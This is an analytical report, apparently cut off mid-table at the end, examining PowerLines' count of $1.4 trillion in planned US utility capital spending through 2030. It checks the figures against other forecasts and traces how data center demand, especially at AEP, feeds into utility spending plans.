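# The PowerLines report on $1.4 trillion of planned US utility spending and the data center boom

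## What the PowerLines report found and the terms it uses

On 14 April 2026 the American nonprofit PowerLines published *Utility Spending is Rising*, a review of what 51 shareholder-owned electricity and gas companies plan to build. It found that they plan to spend at least $1.4 trillion on power plants, lines and other long-lived equipment through 2030, more than 21 percent above the previous year's plans. Thirty-two of the companies named data centers (buildings full of computers that run internet services and artificial intelligence) and growing demand for electricity as a top reason for the spending. Twenty-eight cited extreme weather and the resilience of their systems, and 16 cited the replacement of old equipment. Companies could give more than one reason.

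These companies supply most of the country. CBS News reported in *Data centers could spur a utility spending spree, report finds* that they have 250 million customers. That figure presumably counts people, since the United States has only about 160 million electricity accounts.

PowerLines based the total on what the companies told investors. It read transcripts of their earnings calls for the last quarter of 2025, the accompanying slides and releases, and their annual reports to the federal securities regulator. The figure does not come from filings with the state regulators who decide what customers pay. Those filings can differ from what investors hear, because a company may revise its plan before it next asks for higher rates. PowerLines adds that executives may describe a project to investors as a chance to grow and then justify it to a regulator as needed for reliability. The $1.4 trillion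 is therefore a total of planned spending, which no regulator has approved as a whole.

### PowerLines and its aims

Charles Hua launched PowerLines in September 2024. Travis (2024) reported in *Former DOE officials join new group aiming to cut energy bills* that Hua had been an adviser in the US Department of Energy's loan office under President Biden and was then a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center in California. Before that, Hua worked at Rewiring America, a group that promotes electric heating and appliances in buildings, according to an Acadia Center biography. Hua told the energy podcast Volts that Hua's interest in regulation began at age 16, when a group of students tried to put solar panels on their school's roof and the local utility opposed them.

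PowerLines has changed its stated mission slightly since its launch. Its launch announcement, *New Organization Aims to Lower Americans' Energy Bills By Modernizing Utility Regulation* (2024), gave the goal as "affordable, reliable, and clean energy". Its website now gives the mission as modernizing utility regulation "to lower utility bills and grow the economy", without the word "clean". At launch, PowerLines grouped its reforms under smarter planning, better incentives and greater consumer protection. Hua told Volts that many states make utilities draw up long-range plans for meeting demand, but some of their regulators can only "acknowledge" such a plan. Hua wants those regulators to have the power to reject it. Hua also wants more states to cover the legal costs of groups that represent the public in regulatory proceedings, where the utility pays its own lawyers and consultants with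 customers' money.

PowerLines describes itself as a "nonpartisan consumer education nonprofit". *US electric, gas utility rate requests spike to $4.5B in Q3* (Walton, 2026), an article in the trade publication Utility Dive, calls it an advocacy group, which seems fair because it has a program of reforms and a strategy for reaching lawmakers. PowerLines has partnered with the national associations of governors and state legislators, and in April 2026 it advertised for a manager of federal policy to build relationships in Congress and at the federal energy agencies. Its politically mixed advisory board includes former regulators from Arkansas, California and Michigan, a fellow of the free-market R Street Institute, and a former director of the NAACP's environmental justice program.

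It is harder to establish who funds PowerLines. Hua told Volts in 2024 that it would welcome money from individuals, philanthropies and other institutions. In its job posting *Philanthropic Advisor (Part-Time)* (2026), PowerLines sought a fundraiser with strong ties to foundations and wealthy people and a record of winning six- and seven-figure gifts. The "about" page on its website has a request for donations but no list of donors, so readers cannot tell from it whether any donor has a stake in utility policy. This uncertainty matters less for the $1.4 trillion figure, which anyone can recompute from company documents, than for PowerLines' account of why the figure is so large and what states should do about it.

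### Utilities, their equipment and their regulators

An investor-owned utility is a shareholder-owned company that supplies electricity or gas as a regulated local monopoly, so a household in its territory ordinarily cannot have a rival company run wires to its home. Cities, counties and other public bodies own public utilities, and customers own cooperatives, which are mostly rural. In most states, a city council or the utility's own board sets rates for public utilities and cooperatives, while a state regulator sets rates for investor-owned utilities. The PowerLines total covers only investor-owned utilities. In Ipsos' *Three in four concerned their gas, electricity utility bills will increase* (2026), a poll for PowerLines, 30 percent of bill payers did not know what type of utility served them.

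The three physical parts of an electricity system are generation (the power plants), transmission (the high-voltage lines that carry power over long distances) and distribution (the local poles, wires and substations that bring it to customers). Utilities accounting for about $1 trillion of the planned spending broke their plans down this way, and PowerLines found that 49 percent of that money was for transmission and distribution and 30 percent for generation. The rest was for things such as gas infrastructure and company property. Some investor-owned utilities own all three parts, while others own only wires and buy their power from generating companies.

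Capital spending is money for assets that last for years, such as a substation or a gas-fired power plant. Operating spending covers the day-to-day costs of fuel, wages and maintenance. PowerLines abbreviates these as CapEx and OpEx. A capital plan is the forecast a utility gives investors of its capital spending over several years, usually five.

Load is the demand for electricity at a given moment. Engineers measure it in megawatts, and 1,000 megawatts make a gigawatt, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Household bills mostly charge for energy used over time, in kilowatt-hours, but a utility needs enough plants and lines to meet its highest load of the year, even if that load lasts a few hours. At its launch in 2024, PowerLines cited a forecast that the country's peak load would grow by 38 gigawatts in five years.

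State commissions, also called public utilities commissions or public service commissions, regulate utilities. Each typically has three to seven members, and PowerLines counts about 200 commissioners nationwide, who oversee more than $200 billion of utility spending a year. To change what customers pay, a utility opens a rate case, a formal proceeding in which it sets out its costs and the commission decides how much of them to accept. Consumer groups and large customers can contest the figures. The revenue requirement is the yearly sum the utility may then collect to cover its costs and its permitted profit.

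A utility's profit also depends on its rate base and its return on equity. The rate base is the value of the plants, lines and other assets on which the commission lets the utility earn a return, minus accumulated depreciation. Return on equity is the profit rate the commission allows on the part of the rate base that shareholders, rather than lenders, financed. A new substation therefore adds to the rate base and to profit, while a larger repair crew normally does not.

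Howland (2026), in *Utilities requested $9.2B in rate hikes in Q2*, reported that the largest rate case request that quarter was $1.2 billion, from the Texas company Oncor, largely to pay for transmission and distribution. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that regulators had approved 64 percent of the dollar value that utilities requested over the past five years, according to Martucci (2026) in *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*. PowerLines cites the same figure and compares it with 52 percent over the previous 20 years. Utilities requested $31 billion in 2025, which PowerLines describes as double the previous record.

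### What PowerLines argues

PowerLines treats capital plans as an early sign of rate requests. A utility that builds something will later ask its commission to let it recover the cost, with a profit, so bigger plans now should mean bigger requests in a few years. PowerLines supports this with two charts covering 2016 to 2025. In the first, the industry's annual capital spending correlates with the rate increases that utilities requested, with an R² of 0.81, meaning that a straight line accounts for 81 percent of the variation. In the second, spending correlates more closely with the residential price of electricity, with an R² of 0.96.

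The charts are weaker evidence than those numbers make them seem. Each has ten points, and many things that rose over an inflationary decade would correlate about as closely. They also compare each year's actual spending with requests and prices in the same year, so they do not test whether spending plans precede changes in requests and prices. The claim rests mainly on how ratemaking works. PowerLines cautions that spending does not necessarily raise rates dollar for dollar.

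PowerLines also does not regard higher bills as inevitable. Much of what a utility spends is fixed. A transmission line, for example, costs about the same to own whether it runs half empty or nearly full. If a data center connects to a system with room to spare and pays more than it costs to serve, its payments cover part of the fixed cost and other customers' share falls. Their share rises if the utility has to build a lot for the data center and recovers some of that cost from them, or if it builds for a data center that never arrives. PowerLines thinks the outcome depends on how utilities manage the new demand and how closely commissions examine the spending.

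PowerLines mainly criticizes the regulatory system, which it says rewards utilities for capital spending and gives them little reason to prefer cheaper ways of doing the same job. The alternatives it has in mind are energy efficiency, programs that pay customers to use less power when demand peaks, and grid-enhancing technologies, which are equipment and software that let existing lines carry more power. In *Utilities are Planning to Spend $1.4 Trillion on Capital Expenditures Through 2030*, the press release that accompanied the report, Amy Bandyk of the Citizens Utility Board of Michigan says the group has often found utilities overlooking cheaper alternatives. Groups representing customers who might otherwise disagree over who pays also lent their support. AARP, which represents older people, warned against making households subsidize large new industrial users. The Electricity Consumers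 Resource Council, which represents large industrial users, asked regulators to demand proof that utilities had explored lower-cost options.

PowerLines does not estimate how much of the $1.4 trillion such options could replace. It accepts that an aging grid needs significant investment but says the amount "truly necessary and optimal for consumer benefit" remains uncertain, partly because material written for investors rarely shows which alternatives a company considered. This uncertainty is a good reason to scrutinize the plans more closely, but the report does not measure how much of the spending is excessive.

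PowerLines calculates that utility bills have risen about 40 percent since 2021. Federal data in Pew Research Center's *Many Americans hold utility companies responsible for their rising home energy bills* (2026) show that residential prices rose 27 percent for electricity and 26 percent for gas from 2021 to 2025. Those are prices per unit, so bills would have risen 40 percent over the same years only if homes also used about a tenth more energy. PowerLines also commissioned a survey of 2,036 adults, reported in Ipsos' *Most Americans report higher electricity, gas bills compared to a year ago* (2025), in which 62 percent said their bills had risen over the past year and 73 percent worried about further increases. Ipsos found that by March 2026, over two-thirds of bill payers reported an increase and 77 percent were concerned.

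All 51 companies brought up affordability on their earnings calls, and several promised to keep bill increases below inflation, or bills below the national average, while spending more. Rod West, who runs Algonquin Power, told investors that the public argument over affordability was already affecting how willing regulators were to grant further increases.

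## How the $1.4 trillion total was calculated

PowerLines calculated the $1.4 trillion by adding up the planned spending of 51 companies. Most of the figures come from investor material for the fourth quarter of 2025. The target period was 2026 to 2030. If a company had not updated its plan in that material, PowerLines used its latest available plan, even if it covered different years. Appendix A of the report lists every figure with its period and a link to its source.

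Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told investors that it expected to invest $6.595 billion in 2026, $6.759 billion in 2027 and $24.339 billion over the following three years. These amounts add up to $37.7 billion, which matches the figure in Appendix A.

Each figure covers a whole holding company, a parent that owns one or more utilities and sometimes other businesses. American Electric Power (AEP), for example, owns utilities in eleven states, but its $72 billion is a single entry. Counting by parent avoids counting a subsidiary twice, but it can also include spending unrelated to regulated customers.

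A few entries did not come from earnings calls. PowerLines cites a news article about a private equity takeover for ALLETE, a Minnesota utility, and a note from the credit rating agency Fitch for El Paso Electric. ALLETE's inclusion also contradicts press coverage by Blum (2026), who wrote in *U.S. utilities are planning a $1.4 trillion spending spree, up 30%* that the total does not count privately held companies. ALLETE last traded publicly in December 2025, according to Lehmann, Lowrey and Doerr (2026) of Regulatory Research Associates (RRA), a group within S&P Global that studies utilities.

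### The largest plans and the regional split

Ten companies account for just over half of the money.

| Company | Planned spending ($ billion) | Period | Where it operates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 102.8 | 2026–2030 | Florida, Indiana, Kentucky, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina |
| NextEra | 94.2 | 2026–2030 | Florida |
| Southern Company | 81.2 | 2026–2030 | Alabama, Georgia, Illinois, Mississippi, Tennessee, Virginia |
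| Pacific Gas & Electric | 73.5 | 2026–2030 | California |
| AEP | 72.0 | 2026–2030 | Eleven states, including Ohio and Texas |
| Sempra | 64.9 | 2026–2030 | California, Texas |
| Dominion | 64.7 | 2026–2030 | North Carolina, South Carolina, Virginia |
| Xcel | 60.0 | 2026–2030 | Eight states, including Colorado and Minnesota |
| Exelon | 50.5 | 2025–2029 | Delaware, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Washington, DC |
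| Entergy | 43.5 | 2026–2029 | Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, Texas |
| **Total** | **707.3** | | |

These ten account for 52 percent of the planned spending, based on the figures in Appendix A. PowerLines gives their share as "almost 53 percent" and notes that they serve only about 44 percent of electricity consumers, which makes them look like unusually heavy spenders.

That comparison is probably misleading because PowerLines seems to have calculated the ten companies' share of customers from all US electricity customers, including those of public utilities and cooperatives, but their share of spending from investor-owned companies' plans only. The Edison Electric Institute (EEI), the trade association of investor-owned electric companies, wrote in *Electric Companies to Invest Nearly $208B in 2025 to Strengthen Grid* that its members serve nearly 250 million Americans, a little under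 three-quarters of the population. On that basis, the ten would have around 60 percent of investor-owned companies' customers, which is larger than their share of the spending.

PowerLines found $572.0 billion of planned spending in the South, $272.2 billion in the Midwest, $224.8 billion in the West and $195.4 billion in the Northeast. About $91 billion of the national total is not assigned to a region, because some projects cross regional boundaries and five companies did not report their spending in a way that allowed a split. The South, as defined here, runs from Texas to Maryland. Of the ten largest companies, only Pacific Gas & Electric has no investments there.

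### Adding up the 51 entries

The entries in Appendix A add up to $1,355.4 billion, which PowerLines rounds up and reports as "at least" $1.4 trillion. The sum is lower than that, but there is a good case for the wording because several companies published plans for fewer than five years, and PowerLines counted only what they published.

PowerLines counts 14 plans shorter than five years, but Appendix A lists only ten. AES, Algonquin, Avangrid, Berkshire Hathaway Energy and Hawaiian Electric gave figures for three years, and Alliant, Entergy, Pinnacle West, PPL and UGI for four. PowerLines probably reached 14 by including ALLETE, El Paso Electric, Exelon and Texas-New Mexico Power, whose five-year plans started in 2025 and so leave out 2030.

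If the ten companies whose plans cover less than five years kept spending at the same average yearly rate for the full five years, the total would rise by about $66 billion, to roughly $1.42 trillion. Berkshire Hathaway Energy accounts for $22 billion of the increase, Avangrid for $12 billion and Entergy for $11 billion. This adjustment is crude and probably too low, since most utilities expect their spending to rise each year.

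The total also includes some spending for 2025, which had ended before PowerLines published the report. Seven of the plans began that year, including the four just mentioned and those of AES, Hawaiian Electric and Pinnacle West. If spending under each plan is spread evenly over its years, about $19 billion of the $1,355 billion was for 2025. Replacing that amount with spending for 2030 at the same rate would not change the total.

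The growth figure has caused more confusion than the total. PowerLines measured its 21 percent increase against the previous year's plans, which covered 2025 to 2029 and came to $1.1 trillion. Blum's article gave "more than 27%" in the text and 30 percent in the headline. Dividing 1.4 by 1.1 gives 27 percent, so Blum evidently worked from the rounded totals. *US utilities planning record-breaking capital spending* (Tamborrino, 2026) correctly kept the 21 percent. A 21 percent increase to $1,355 billion implies an earlier total of about $1,120 billion, which rounds to $1.1 trillion.

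Individual companies' announcements are consistent with an average increase of about that size. Energy Central's *Energy earnings roundup* listed increases over previous plans of 30 percent at FirstEnergy, 20 percent at DTE and 9 percent at Exelon, and an increase of 18 percent at Duke since November 2025.

Part of the 21 percent increase comes from the different periods the two totals cover, rather than from companies planning to spend more in any given year. The newer total drops 2025 and adds 2030. EEI expected its members to spend about $208 billion in 2025, while the new plans average $271 billion a year. If spending in 2030 matches that average, the change of period accounts for roughly a quarter of the increase.

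### Doubtful entries and what the dollars include

The figure for National Grid, $35 billion of planned spending in New York and Massachusetts, has the oldest source. PowerLines gives the period as 2026 to 2030 but cites a press release from May 2024, well over a year before the earnings season PowerLines was reviewing, so the figure probably covers an earlier period.

Exelon's $50.5 billion is also out of date. Exelon presented a newer plan with its fourth-quarter results, but it covered only four years, and PowerLines used the latest five-year plan. PowerLines described the $50.5 billion as an increase of $3.3 billion, or 9 percent, but a $3.3 billion rise to $50.5 billion is 7 percent. The figures do fit the newer plan, which Energy Central put at $41.3 billion, up 9 percent. PowerLines seems to have attached the new plan's growth to the old plan's total. Using the older plan has little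 effect on the national total, since it averages $10.1 billion a year and the newer one averages $10.3 billion.

PowerLines does not explain which of NextEra's businesses it counted in the company's $94.2 billion. NextEra owns Florida Power & Light, a regulated utility, but it also has a large business that builds wind, solar and battery projects around the country and sells their output under contract. PowerLines lists only Florida next to NextEra's name, which suggests that the figure is for the utility. But the figure comes from a securities filing by the parent company, and a note in the report says that all the figures are for entire holding companies.

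This could matter for bills, because a Florida household does not pay for a wind farm that NextEra builds under contract in another state. The total would change less, since even if half of the $94.2 billion were for the contract business, the remaining planned spending would be about $1.31 trillion, or $1.37 trillion with the shorter plans extended to five years.

The total may also mix currencies. Fortis and Emera are Canadian companies that report in Canadian dollars, and PowerLines does not mention converting their figures. Appendix A lists $34.8 billion for the two combined. If that amount is in Canadian dollars, the total is about $10 billion too high, or less than 1 percent.

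The total includes spending on gas as well as electricity. UGI and Chesapeake Utilities, both listed in Appendix A, mainly distribute gas, and many of the larger companies supply both. PowerLines does not give a separate total for gas. Power Magazine's *Investor-Owned Utilities to Spend $1.1T in Grid Boost as Power Demand Spirals* (2025) reported EEI's estimate that gas infrastructure would account for 14 percent of investor-owned electric companies' capital spending in 2025, or $29 billion. EEI's category covers pipelines and local delivery but not gas-fired power plants. If the share is similar in PowerLines' total, about $190 billion is for gas and would not appear in electricity bills.

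PowerLines also does not say whether its dollars are nominal, meaning that they include expected inflation. They almost certainly are, because PowerLines copied the companies' own figures, and companies normally tell investors how many dollars they expect to spend each year. If inflation is 3 percent a year and spending is the same each year, $1,355 billion over five years would be worth about $1,280 billion in 2026 dollars. Comparing the total with past spending therefore overstates the growth in actual construction.

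### Other counts of the same spending

RRA published its own forecast nine days after PowerLines. In it, Lehmann and colleagues expected 46 electricity and gas companies to spend $1.295 trillion from 2026 to 2030, which is $60 billion less than the sum of Appendix A. The two groups of companies differ. For example, RRA dropped ALLETE when its shares stopped trading, and it includes Atmos Energy, a gas utility not among PowerLines' 51.

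The two sources also sometimes give different figures for the same company. Lehmann and colleagues wrote that Sempra's spending through 2030 could exceed $74 billion, while PowerLines lists $64.9 billion. One possible reason is that Sempra owns only part of Oncor, its Texas utility, and one figure counts all of Oncor's spending while the other counts only Sempra's share.

RRA's forecast has the advantage of yearly figures. Lehmann and colleagues put spending at $259 billion in 2026, $276 billion in 2027 and $277 billion in 2028, after roughly $200 billion in 2025. That leaves about $483 billion of the total for 2029 and 2030, or $242 billion a year. Spending probably appears to fall because some utilities have not published figures that far ahead, not because they plan to cut back so sharply. If so, RRA's total is too low for the same reason as PowerLines'.

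Bloomberg Law's *AI-Power Boom to Drive $1.1 Trillion in US Utility Grid Spending* (2025) reported that EEI found investor-owned electric companies had spent $765 billion in the five years through 2024 and forecast that they would spend more than $1.1 trillion over the next five. The sum of Appendix A is 77 percent higher than the $765 billion. This comparison does not adjust for inflation or for differences in which companies each group counts.

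EEI's $1.1 trillion also matches the baseline that PowerLines used for its growth figure. EEI argues that the investment will lower costs by serving a larger customer base, while PowerLines treats it as a warning about bills, so it is reassuring that they agree on the size.

However, these counts all rest on what companies have announced. Lehmann and colleagues say they draw on investor presentations and annual reports, much as PowerLines did. Agreement among the counts is good evidence that PowerLines added up the plans correctly, but it is not independent evidence that the companies will spend the money.

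### How much of their plans utilities carry out

PowerLines notes that actual capital spending has averaged about 95 percent of projected spending over the past ten years, based on data from EEI. EEI's *Industry Capital Expenditures* (2024) gives both the projected and actual spending for eight of those years.

| Year | Projected ($ billion) | Actual ($ billion) | Actual as a share of projection |
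|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 120.8 | 112.5 | 93% |
| 2017 | 122.8 | 113.1 | 92% |
| 2018 | 127.1 | 119.2 | 94% |
| 2019 | 135.6 | 123.8 | 91% |
| 2020 | 139.8 | 132.7 | 95% |
| 2021 | 143.3 | 134.1 | 94% |
| 2022 | 154.7 | 147.7 | 95% |
| 2023 | 167.8 | 171.9 | 102% |

The average is 95 percent, as claimed, but the forecasts are very short. EEI says it compiles each projection during the year in question, and it dates the ones for 2022 and 2023 to September, when companies had already done most of the year's spending. An error of 5 percent with a few months to go is weak evidence of how well the same companies can predict spending four or five years ahead.

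EEI warns that companies as a group usually overestimate spending for the current year and underestimate it for the following two. Current-year spending probably falls short because projects slip into the next year. Spending in the later years may exceed the estimates because companies leave projects out of their plans until they are fairly sure of them.

The forecasts for 2026 show how large the underestimates can be. In July 2024, EEI expected utilities to spend $202.8 billion in 2026. By April 2026, RRA expected $259 billion, 28 percent more. The two groups track slightly different companies, but this explains little of the gap, since their October 2025 forecasts for 2025 were only about 3 percent apart.

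RRA's own forecasts have also risen quickly. In October 2025, S&P Global (2025) published RRA forecasts of $227.8 billion for 2026, $233.3 billion for 2027 and $214.8 billion for 2028. Six months later, the combined forecast for those three years was 20 percent higher, and the 2028 forecast alone was 29 percent higher. Some of the increase probably came from companies publishing 2028 figures for the first time, rather than deciding to build more.

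Forecasts of current-year spending have continued to be too high. EEI's *U.S. Electric Companies Projected to Invest More Than $1.1 Trillion* (2025) reports actual spending of $178.2 billion in 2024, or 96 percent of what EEI had projected that July. For 2025, RRA forecast $214.7 billion in October and later reported roughly $200 billion, or 93 percent. If companies fall short by 5 to 7 percent again in 2026, they will spend between $241 billion and $246 billion, still over a fifth more than in 2025.

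The record gives some reason to expect the five-year total to turn out too low rather than too high. I would not give that record much weight, though, because actual spending rose in every year it covers. The data include no period in which demand fell short of expectations or regulators refused to pay for a large part of what companies wanted to build. Lehmann and colleagues think affordability is becoming "a binding constraint on what utilities can earn and build". If they are right, the past decade may be a poor guide to the next five years.

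### Revisions since April 2026

Several companies have raised their spending plans since PowerLines counted them. Xcel's new five-year plan is $70 billion, up from $60 billion in Appendix A (Utility Dive, *Exelon eyes $8B in storage*, 2026). AEP's plan rose from $72 billion to $100 billion (Utility Dive, *GE Vernova’s gas turbine orders slow*, 2026), and PPL's rose from $23 billion to $25 billion (DiGangi, *PPL increases capital plan to $25B with proposed Kentucky gas plant*, 2026).

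These three changes would raise the sum of the figures in Appendix A by $40 billion, or 3 percent, to about $1,395 billion.

Sempra expects to increase Oncor's spending plan in Texas by 20 percent because of growing demand, DiGangi reported in November in *Sempra expects 20% increase to Oncor's spending plan, driven by load growth* (2026). Exelon has barely changed its plan, which rose from the $41.3 billion it announced early in the year to $41.7 billion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Exelon Q3 2026* (2026).

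Some of the increase again comes from a change in the years the plans cover. PPL's $25 billion plan starts in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *PPL Q3 2026 Earnings* (2026), whereas the plan in Appendix A started in 2026. Xcel and AEP probably now start their plans a year later too. This usually replaces a year of lower spending with one of higher spending, so the total rises even if nothing else has changed.

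The plans grew even as executives became more careful about how they presented them. Lutz (2026), in *2026 Q3 earnings roundup*, found that after the November elections executives talked less about the data centers waiting to connect and more about the variety of customers behind rising demand. They also stressed their concern about affordability and good relations with incoming officials.

The $1,395 billion figure is only a partial update because it changes three of the 51 entries and mixes plans for different years. Most utilities publish fourth-quarter results in February, so a proper comparison with the April total won't be possible until early 2027.

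## How data center demand enters utility spending plans

In PowerLines' tally of the earnings calls, 32 of 51 companies cited data centers and load growth. The tally counts each company once, whether it plans to spend $102.8 billion, like Duke, or $1.2 billion, like the New England utility Unitil. It therefore doesn't measure how much of the $1.4 trillion comes from data centers and load growth.

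The category also covers more than data centers, so a company that expects new factories or more households could be included. PowerLines says in one passage that the 32 companies cited data centers and load growth as top drivers of their capital plans, and in another that they "explicitly mentioned data centers as a driver of current or future growth projections". A company can mention data centers in a growth forecast without building its capital plan around them, and PowerLines does not explain which test it used.

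The count also depends on what executives want to tell investors. Lutz found that by November they were talking less about data centers, so a new count might be lower even though planned spending has grown.

A company's stated reason for its spending may also reveal little about individual projects. FirstEnergy's finance chief told investors that its $36.2 billion plan was "100%" focused on reliability and resilience, but Utility Dive reported in October 2026 that the company's data center pipeline had grown to 26 gigawatts. Both could be true, since a new line can serve a data center and also relieve a worn-out line. Anyone calculating the data center share of such a plan would first have to decide how to divide the cost of equipment that serves several purposes.

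PowerLines reports that nine utilities each expect more than 5 gigawatts of growth from new facilities. AEP alone expected 56 gigawatts, so the nine together expect at least 96. When PowerLines launched in 2024, it cited a forecast that peak load across the whole country would grow by 38 gigawatts in five years. The difference is probably partly because the outlook changed very quickly and partly because much of the 96 gigawatts will not arrive on time.

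### From inquiry to connected load

A data center developer usually starts by asking a utility how much power a site could have and when. If the answer is encouraging, the developer files a formal request, and the utility studies whether its lines and substations could carry the extra load and what it would need to build. The developer may then sign a letter of agreement, which commits it to some early costs, and later an electric service agreement, which sets the terms of supply. After construction, the load grows over months or years as the developer fills the buildings with computers. The names and order of these steps vary between utilities.

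A project in New Haven, Indiana, gives an idea of how long this takes. According to AEP's *Submission of Supplemental Projects for Inclusion in the Local Plan* (2026), a customer there wants up to 480 megawatts by November 2026, rising to 1,200 megawatts by July 2029. AEP first presented the request at a planning meeting in December 2023. It presented a solution in November 2024 and submitted the project for its local transmission plan in January 2026. If the project stays on schedule, the customer will wait almost three years from the first meeting for any power and more than five and a half years for the full load.

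AEP counts a load as contracted once the customer has signed either a letter of agreement or an electric service agreement. The company described all of this load as "firm" on its February 2026 earnings call, according to the Equibles transcript. But the two documents do not bind a customer equally. AEP's electric service agreements are take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for a minimum amount of power even if it uses less.

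In Texas, AEP relies on letters of agreement. AEP's *Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) says these require a customer to secure land, complete the connection studies, provide a detailed load forecast and pay for the related infrastructure. Texas accounted for 45 of the 69 gigawatts that AEP counted as contracted in July 2026, so letters of agreement backed at least 65 percent of the total.

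Much more load has been requested but not contracted. The Fly, a financial news service, reported in October 2025 that AEP had requests for 190 gigawatts beyond the 28 gigawatts it had under contract. In July 2026 AEP put the figure at 195 gigawatts. Its finance chief, Trevor Mihalik, said almost 100 gigawatts were waiting in Texas beyond the contracted 45 and added, "we know not all of that will come on".

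Some of these requests are probably duplicates. A developer that wants one data center has good reason to approach several utilities, because it can't know which will offer power soonest, and a request costs little compared with a long delay. Each utility counts the same data center in its queue, so anyone who adds up the queues counts it several times. Senate Bill 6, a 2025 Texas law, makes large customers disclose whether they have a similar request pending.

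Signed agreements should include fewer duplicates because developers have to put up money to sign them. AEP had collected nearly $2 billion in cash or collateral for its 45 gigawatts in Texas, or about $44 million per gigawatt. But a gigawatt of AI data centers costs tens of billions of dollars to build and equip, so a developer could afford to reserve capacity it might not use.

### How megawatts become plants, substations and lines

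A customer like the one in New Haven needs a delivery point, which usually means a new substation and short lines connecting it to the grid. If the surrounding network can't carry the extra 1,200 megawatts, the utility also has to strengthen lines farther away. A utility that owns power plants adds the new load to its forecast of peak demand, along with a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather. If the total exceeds the capacity it expects to have, it plans to build or buy the difference.

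AEP's forecasts seem to assume that every customer under contract will connect on time and draw its full load at the same hour. Utility Dive reported in October 2025 that the company expected its peak load to rise from 37 gigawatts to 65 gigawatts by 2030. That increase of 28 gigawatts is exactly the amount then under contract. The same method applied to the 84 gigawatts that AEP had under contract a year later would give a peak of 121 gigawatts, more than three times the 2025 level.

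In 2025, AEP's utilities planned to add about 27.2 gigawatts of generation through 2035, including 12.8 gigawatts fired by gas. *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines* (Howland, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the company had secured 13 gigawatts of gas turbines and had options on another 10. AEP expects to install the 13 gigawatts by 2031, but its capital plan then included only about half of that capacity. Mihalik said the optional turbines could replace coal and gas plants due to retire, so a turbine order isn't necessarily a sign of data center demand.

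Long-distance lines are also expensive. ERCOT (2026), which operates most of the Texas grid, published a July 2026 proposal for the Texas Panhandle that includes 632 miles of new 765-kilovolt line, the highest voltage in use in the United States. The project would cost about $11.5 billion, including substations, 13 large transformers and other equipment. AEP Texas would spend $3.1 billion of that. Lines like these can carry power from new plants as well as to new customers, so their cost is hard to assign to particular data centers.

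### AEP's contracts and capital plan

AEP announced new load figures every quarter between October 2025 and October 2026, but it changed its capital plan less often.

| Announced | New load under contract (gigawatts) | Capital plan ($ billion) | Plan years |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 28 | 72 | 2026–2030 |
| February 2026 | 56 | 72 | 2026–2030 |
| May 2026 | 63 | 78 | 2026–2030 |
| July 2026 | 69 | 78 | 2026–2030 |
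| October 2026 | 84 | 100 | 2027–2031 |

When AEP (2025) announced the $72 billion plan, it said 28 gigawatts of new load supported the plan. About half of that was in Texas. According to Utility Dive, Mihalik told investors that about 80 percent of the new load came from hyperscalers, companies such as Google and Meta that run very large data centers. The rest came from industrial projects, including a steel mill in West Virginia.

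Four months later, AEP (2026) doubled the load figure to 56 gigawatts, mostly because contracts in Texas rose from 13 to 36 gigawatts. The plan stayed at $72 billion and did not include the additional 28 gigawatts, according to MarketBeat's *American Electric Power Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*, although AEP had identified $5 billion to $8 billion of further investment. The $72 billion that PowerLines counted toward its national total therefore reflected only half of the load AEP was then announcing.

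That plan included $30 billion for transmission, $21 billion for generation, $17 billion for distribution and $4 billion for other investments. In May, AEP (2026) raised the total to $78 billion, which it attributed to new transmission projects in two regional grids that do not cover most of Texas and to gas-fired generation in Indiana. The 5 gigawatts it had signed in Texas since February did not add to the plan. Data centers accounted for nearly 90 percent of the 63 gigawatts then under contract, according to MarketBeat's *American Electric Power Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*.

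The gap between contracts and spending was widest in Texas. Mihalik told analysts in July that the $78 billion plan generally assumed 13 gigawatts of new connections there, compared with 45 gigawatts under contract. He expected spending in Texas to rise but warned them not to assume it would triple.

In October, AEP announced its $100 billion plan through 2031, citing growing demand for electricity (dpa-AFX, *AEP Announces $100 Bln Five-Year Capital Plan; Raises 2026 Earnings Outlook*, 2026). Its contracted load had risen 22 percent to 84 gigawatts, mainly because of a 10.4-gigawatt data center that SB Energy is planning in Ohio (Howland, *AEP increases investment plan 30% on generation, transmission spending*, 2026). This is almost certainly the Piketon site, since AEP was negotiating with SB Energy over transmission there in July.

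In a year, AEP's contracted load tripled while its capital plan grew by 39 percent, partly because the new plan drops 2026 and adds 2031. Spending per contracted gigawatt fell from $2.6 billion to $1.2 billion. One reason is that AEP Texas owns wires but no power plants, so other companies supply the generation. Another is that much of the plan would go ahead without new customers. AEP's chief executive, Bill Fehrman, told analysts that he avoids standard figures for the cost of a mile of line or a kilowatt of generation because projects differ too much.

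AEP doesn't expect to connect all of this load by 2030. On the July call, Mihalik described the 69 gigawatts as additions "through 2030", including the 45 gigawatts in Texas. Later in his remarks, he said AEP had submitted those 45 gigawatts to ERCOT with forecast dates running to 2032. He also acknowledged that ERCOT's review and the supply of generation could delay some connections.

The Ohio site's buildout could also run past 2030. In an investor slide, AEP (2026) expects its transmission to begin serving Piketon in 2029, but in the spring of 2026 the company was still early in planning the route, and state and federal regulators had yet to approve parts of the project. The New Haven customer plans to spend more than two and a half years growing from 480 to 1,200 megawatts, so a site almost nine times as large is unlikely to reach full load within two years of opening. The 84 gigawatts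 is better understood as the amount customers have signed for than as a forecast of load in 2030.

### Plans at five other large utilities

PowerLines breaks down the plans of Duke, Southern, Dominion, Xcel and Entergy by type of equipment, but not by the customers who will use it.

| Company | Generation ($ billion) | Transmission and distribution ($ billion) | Other ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
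|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke | 50.8 | 39.6 | 12.4 | 102.8 |
| Southern | 22.0 | 20.0 | 39.2 | 81.2 |
| AEP | 21.0 | 47.0 | 4.0 | 72.0 |
| Dominion | 25.9 | 29.1 | 9.7 | 64.7 |
| Xcel | 23.5 | 29.2 | 7.3 | 60.0 |
| Entergy | 24.9 | 17.4 | 1.2 | 43.5 |

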